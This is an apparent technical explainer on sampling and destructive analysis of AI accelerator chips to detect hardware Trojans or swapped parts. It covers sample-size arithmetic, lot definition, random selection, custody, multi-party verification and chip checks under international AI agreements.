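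Plant-health inspectors use the same arithmetic. According to *Adaptive sampling method to monitor low-risk pathways with limited surveillance resources* (2023), 600 samples give them a 95% probability of detecting contamination of 0.5% or more. Few buyers could afford to destroy accelerators in such numbers. At $30,000 each, the H100 price used in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 299 accelerators would cost about $9 million, excluding laboratory work.

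The 95% means that a lot with that share of altered chips would pass at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the lot is good. Suppose the buyer believes beforehand that one delivery in ten contains 1% altered chips and the rest contain none. Finding three clean chips lowers the probability that this delivery is bad only from 10% to 9.7%, because a bad delivery would pass such a test 97% of the time. With 299 clean chips, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

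### One chip for a mask, thousands for a swap

A change in the masks appears in every die made from them, so D equals N. If the laboratory can detect the change, one chip is enough, although a second helps distinguish alterations from dust.

Small dies are an exception, because a mask often carries several copies of a small die side by side, and an attacker could change just one of them. With six copies, only a sixth of the chips would carry the change, and the buyer would have to examine 17 randomly drawn chips and find them all clean to rule it out with 95% confidence. Six chips would be enough if the buyer could use the maker's records to pick one from each position on the mask. The H100's die nearly fills the printable area, so its mask has room for only one copy.

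When only a few chips in a batch have been swapped for altered ones, a buyer may have to destroy much of the batch to find one. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on chips that detect Trojans while they run, calculates the share a buyer would have to destroy for a 99% chance of finding a Trojan. It gives 8% for 50 altered chips among 100,000, 58% for five among 10,000, and 99% for a single altered chip. (The exact formula gives about 9% and 60% for the first two.) The paper concludes that buyers need non-destructive methods when the altered chips are few or the batch is small.

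When only a few chips are bad, the chance of finding one depends on the fraction of the lot that the laboratory examines. A random sample of n chips from a lot of N has an n/N chance of including any particular chip, however good the microscope is. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) shows the same effect in data audits, where checking 10% of the items has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of fifty bad items but only a 10% chance of catching a single bad one. An operator who destroyed 30 of 10,000 accelerators, the most that the military inspection standard normally asks for, would have a 1.5% chance of including at least one of five swapped parts.

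An attack at the factory can also affect only a few chips, as with the second mask that Ashok and colleagues imagined. *TPAD* says a maker of design software with close ties to a foundry might get a limited number of Trojan chips made alongside clean ones.

A small chance of discovery may still deter an attacker with a lot to lose. Flashbots suggests expressing the protection as the largest reward for which an attack would not be worthwhile. In the simplest version, an attacker who gains R by succeeding and loses C if caught, with a probability of q, should hold back if

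R < C × q ÷ (1 − q)

If a foundry has a 5% chance of being caught and would lose $10 billion in business as a result, an attack makes sense only if the reward exceeds about $530 million. The same sample does little to deter an intelligence service that can plausibly deny involvement, because it would lose little if the attack were detected. Flashbots itself does not consider the threat of detection a sufficient guarantee.

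### When more chips do not help

The formula with s assumes that the laboratory's misses are independent, so missing an alteration on one chip does not change the chance of missing it on the next. This is reasonable for misses caused by dust, which falls in different places on each chip. The assumption is wrong for an alteration that the method cannot detect, such as a cell replaced with one that looks identical.

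Suppose a laboratory finds half of the alterations in a trial. If dust caused all the misses, examining ten chips with the same mask change leaves only a 0.1% chance of missing it on every one. But if half of the trial alterations used lookalike cells, and the laboratory missed exactly those, it would find any other mask change on the first chip and would never find a lookalike. Its chance of missing the change would then be 50% however many chips it examined. The figure of 598 chips in the table therefore applies if dust caused the misses, but not if lookalikes did.

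A single sensitivity figure does not separate random misses from alterations that the method cannot reveal, but a laboratory can measure the difference. For each trial alteration it missed, it should examine the same cell on another chip. If the alteration is obvious there, the miss was random and examining more chips will help. If it is invisible there too, the laboratory should name that type of alteration in its report and leave it out of the calculation.

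Examiners can also miss the same change on every chip because the layout file was falsified, the threshold was badly chosen or a reviewer always dismisses the same kind of picture. In these cases, changing the method helps more than examining more chips. At 28 nm, for example, checking via positions revealed the three replaced cells that the template method had missed. A buyer who can afford two chips for a mask check should consider having one examined from the back and the other from the wiring side, or sending them to different laboratories.

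### Defining the lot

Before anyone draws a sample, the parties have to write down which chips it will represent. The definition should follow the threat.

| Lot defined by | What its chips have in common | Threat it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mask revision | The pattern on every layer | Changes to the layout file or masks |
| Wafer lot | Wafers, usually up to 25, that went through the factory together | Changed doping; a second set of masks used for one run |
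| Date code | The week of manufacture marked on the package | Dies exchanged during packaging |
| Shipment | The people who stored and carried the chips | Parts swapped in distribution or transport |

Buyers can read a chip's date code and know which shipment it came in, but normally only the maker can tell which wafer lot or mask revision it came from. One date code may also cover dies from several wafer lots. In an accelerator with several dies, a finding about the compute die does not apply to the memory beside it.

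If a shipment contains three lots of equal size and the buyer draws all 30 samples from one of them, the result provides no evidence about swaps in the other two. A clean result from ten chips per lot excludes an altered share above 9.5% in the whole shipment, but only a share above 26% in any one lot. A buyer who suspects one lot should draw most of the sample from that lot and report the results for each lot separately.

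### Drawing the sample

The seller should neither choose the samples nor learn which chips the laboratory will examine while the seller can still exchange them. The buyer should therefore draw the sample after delivery, from the full list of serial numbers. The buyer first fixes the list and gives its hash to everyone concerned. The buyer then enters a number that nobody could have known at that time, such as the next national lottery result, into an agreed program that selects the chips. Anyone with the list can repeat the calculation.

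Destroying the spares on the shelf is easier but risky, because an attacker may have expected this. Accelerators that failed in service are useful for checking masks, but they aren't a random sample of the fleet, and swapped parts might fail more or less often than genuine ones.

A chip drawn for testing that cannot be found must count as a failure. Otherwise, someone could hide an altered chip by deliberately losing it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* likewise treats its formulas as detection probabilities only if the auditor recognises defects and counts missing items as failures.

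*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an authority could sample chips from working data centers to check whether exported chips have left their authorised location. The US export control agency would keep a central register of owners, pick serial numbers at random and demand the chips at short notice. A reserve chip would replace each requested chip while it was away, and a late arrival or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation or a visit.

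In a destructive check, the replacement chip would stay in the machine permanently, so it should come from the same lot and be on the list before the draw. Otherwise, the operator gradually fills its machines with chips that never had a chance of being selected.

### Keeping track of the chips

Someone could still swap a chip selected for testing on its way to the laboratory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large AI training runs, has the inspector first confirm that the chip's serial number is the one requested, either where the chip is installed or at a neutral site. If the chip holds a secret key, the examiner can also request a signed response from it when it leaves its machine and again in the laboratory just before opening its package.

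In between, ordinary seals and cameras help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check numbered tamper-evident seals on nuclear materials. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes video surveillance of AI chips in data centers, in storage and in transit. The record should name everyone who held the chip, so that the buyer knows who could have swapped it if it turns out to be a substitute.

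The chips that remain in service also need monitoring, because a clean sample drawn in January is no evidence about an accelerator installed in March. The operator should log every replacement and treat the new chips as a separate lot. It can also request a signed response from every chip at regular intervals, which takes little effort and would reveal many swaps. Flashbots suggests repeating the physical verification every few months on a new random sample.

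### Using a verified chip to check the others

Dorschel and colleagues describe a range of inspection methods, from nondestructive imaging of every chip to destructive, high-resolution analysis of a small random sample. A buyer can combine the two, using nondestructive measurements to check whether the chips resemble one another and destructive analysis to establish what a clean chip should look like.

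Before taking the sample chips apart, the laboratory has to record how much current they draw, the magnetic fields above them, their signal delays and, where possible, their infrared images. If the sample chips prove clean, the operator can compare every other chip with these measurements.

Checking every chip helps greatly against swaps, even with an unreliable test. Suppose that five of 10,000 chips are substitutes and that a quick measurement has a 20% chance of recognising each one. Measuring all 10,000 has a 67% chance of finding at least one substitute if the misses are independent. The chance falls to 20% if the five are identical and the measurement recognises either all or none of them. Destroying 30 random chips has a 1.5% chance of finding a substitute.

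The operator can then send the oddest chips to the laboratory. If the measurement flags three of the five substitutes and 1% of the good chips, there are about 103 suspects. Destroying ten of these at random has a 27% chance of catching at least one substitute, compared with 0.5% for ten chips drawn from the whole lot. Chips picked as suspects do not count towards the random sample, so the buyer should report the two groups separately.

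This method works only if the verified chips are clean, because any alteration that the destructive check could not detect will become part of the standard for all the others. Conditions such as temperature, voltage and firmware must also be the same for every chip. Good chips vary, and three verified chips give only a rough idea of how much. The operator will reject good chips if the accepted range is too narrow and accept chips containing Trojans if it is too wide.

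The measurement must also be able to detect the alteration. Flashbots describes IRIS (Infra-Red, In-Situ), which images a chip through its silicon with short-wave infrared light. It can show that an area contains more transistors than it should, but not how they are connected. Flashbots estimates that a trigger comparing a 64-bit number with a fixed value needs more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors, and hopes IRIS could detect one. At the H100's average density, 400 transistors fit into a square about 2 µm wide. *TPAD* gives the resolution of optical and infrared imaging as 2 to 3 µm, so such a trigger would be at or below the limit. Replacing one gate with another of the same size would be far below it.

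Designers can make the comparison easier. *TPAD* cites a proposal for filler cells that strongly reflect near-infrared light, so that an image from the back shows where someone has replaced them. This requires access to the back of the die. For finished parts, the paper's procedure involves removing each package, polishing the die and repackaging it in a trusted facility. Few operators would accept this for chips they intend to use.

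### Convincing people who were not there

A buyer who watched the analysis may be satisfied with it, but a bank that rents the buyer's machines has only the buyer's word, and the chip no longer exists. The notes of a 2024 Flashbots workshop, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, start from this problem. They reject sampling by the buyer alone, because the buyer might collude with the manufacturer and has to convince many other parties. The participants sketched a public procedure:

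1. The manufacturer enters every chip of a batch in a public register. It may include some deliberately altered chips and commit itself in advance to a secret list of them.
2. A randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers, determines which chips the verifiers will examine. Whistleblowers can nominate others if they put down a deposit.
3. The verifiers publish their results, and the manufacturer reveals which chips it had altered.
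4. The beacon assigns the remaining chips to buyers at random.

The random assignment defends against targeted attacks. A manufacturer that wants to spy on one bank cannot direct an altered chip to it, and altering enough chips to be sure of reaching the bank would make discovery much more likely. Random assignment does not prevent someone from swapping chips afterwards.

The planted chips are meant to catch laboratories that skip the work. If a laboratory secretly passes half its chips without examining them, it has only about a 3% chance of examining all five planted chips. Altering the laboratory's copy of the layout, as suggested earlier, is a much cheaper way to measure its sensitivity, but a laboratory could pass that test by photographing one chip and reusing the pictures for the rest. According to the workshop notes, planting chips requires the manufacturer's help and could create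 new opportunities for attack.

The participants did not finish a protocol, and they left two disputes unresolved. In the first, a verifier passes a chip that the manufacturer then reveals as planted. The verifier may have been careless, or the manufacturer may have listed an ordinary chip to discredit the verifier. In the second, a verifier reports a Trojan in a chip that is not on the manufacturer's list of planted chips. The Trojan may be real, or the verifier may be mistaken or lying. Both disputes are hard to settle because the analysis destroys the chip, which was the main evidence.

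A practical rule would be for the laboratory to stop as soon as it finds a difference that it can't explain, leave that layer in place and invite the other parties to image the spot themselves. If it is working from the back, the wiring above the suspicious cells will still be there for them to examine. The workshop notes suggest analysing chips in public, like some vote recounts, but this would be less practical because few observers would sit through weeks of imaging and few manufacturers would let them.

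Even then, someone has to show which chip the half-dismantled die came from. The participants considered a hardware watermark but had not worked out how it would function. Until someone does, the laboratory has to rely on the custody record to link the die to its chip, and perhaps on the serial number in the fuses if it has not yet removed them.

Retained samples help with some disputes. The buyer can draw twice as many chips as it needs and leave half, sealed, with a neutral party. If the laboratory reports a change in the masks, a rival laboratory can open a retained chip and look in the same place. If the first chip was a rare substitute, the retained ones will probably be clean, which neither confirms nor refutes the report. The only evidence is then the remains of the first chip, the raw images and the witnesses.

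Raw images are more credible if the laboratory sends the other parties a hash of each image on the day it takes it, although a hash does not show that the image was genuine when it was hashed. Flashbots suggests using microscopes that sign their own images, but admits that it has not investigated how hard it would be to fake a Trojan.

In its later scheme, a second, randomly chosen verifier checks every reported Trojan, and some of the chips that passed are inspected again. The scheme assumes that inspection leaves the chip intact. With destructive analysis, rival laboratories can each examine different chips made from the same masks, which also reduces the risk of shared mistakes. If they are investigating a suspected substitute, they have to work on the same die. One laboratory removes the layers, and both image each layer before it is removed.

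### Sampled chips under international AI agreements

Inspectors could also sample chips to check the reporting or limiting mechanisms that AI agreements might require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists delayering a random sample, imaging it and verifying its circuits as one way to confirm that hardware matches its disclosed design, with oversight of manufacturing as an alternative or an addition. It classifies these methods as technically challenging.

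Sampling works better for this purpose than for detecting espionage, because the violations that matter would usually involve many chips. Baker proposes that inspectors select a random sample of chips by their identifiers, often at short notice, and check them for tampering. He notes that this works when a violation involves a large number of chips and compliant chips do not vastly outnumber them. If a state had disabled the mechanism in a tenth of its chips, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, assuming the test always detects tampering. Sampling would very likely miss a few altered chips, but those would add little to a state's computing power.

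If inspectors need an answer quickly, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that for a chip with up to 100 layers, they prepare a separate copy for each layer and image them all at once, though this takes more equipment and more chips. This works for a change in the masks, because every copy has it. It is much weaker against a mixture of good and bad chips. If an alteration is visible on three layers and a tenth of the chips carry it, only the three copies prepared for those layers could reveal it, and there is a 27% chance that at least one of them is altered. Fully analyzing the same 100 chips would almost certainly find the alteration.

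Another option, suggested by Wasil and colleagues, is for inspectors to examine a sample of chips at the factory, possibly midway through production. If they took a wafer before its upper wiring was added, the laboratory would have much less delayering to do. But they would learn nothing about the later production steps or what happened to the chips after they left the factory.

Such inspections would expose design secrets to a rival state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests leaving the work to a small group of experts from each country under strict information security. If separate devices monitor the AI hardware, both sides can agree on a simple, open design for them. The state that hosts the devices will want to be sure that they contain nothing for espionage or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes scanning the devices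 and taking a random sample apart. For small chips like the security chip described earlier, a sample of dozens would be affordable.

### How to word a clean result

"The shipment contains no Trojans" is a sentence that no laboratory can justify. An honest report states which chips the sample represents, what the laboratory compared and how well it finds alterations. It also keeps the conclusion about the masks separate from the one about individual parts. For an invented shipment of 10,000 security controllers, it might read:

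> The laboratory examined ten controllers, drawn at random from the 10,000 in the shipment after delivery. All ten reached the laboratory, and each confirmed its identity with a signed response just before the package was opened. The laboratory imaged the standard cells of each main die from the back, compared them with layout revision B2, and found no difference that it could not explain. The hash of the layout file matches the one the designer signed before manufacture. The laboratory did not check the wiring above the cells, the doping, the fuses, the firmware or the design itself, and 0.7% of the cells belong to types that it cannot tell apart in these images. To test the laboratory, the buyer's engineer secretly altered 100 cells in a copy of the layout, none of them to one of those types. The laboratory found all 100, so its sensitivity to such changes is probably at least 97%. The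 clean result is therefore strong evidence that the masks used for these ten dies contain no such change. According to the foundry's records, which the laboratory did not verify, the same masks were used for the other 9,990. Some controllers in the shipment could still be altered. If 27% or more of them carried such a change, a sample of ten would come out clean at most 5% of the time, but the result does not rule out smaller shares. If someone had exchanged five controllers for altered ones, there is a 99.5% chance that the sample would have included none of them.
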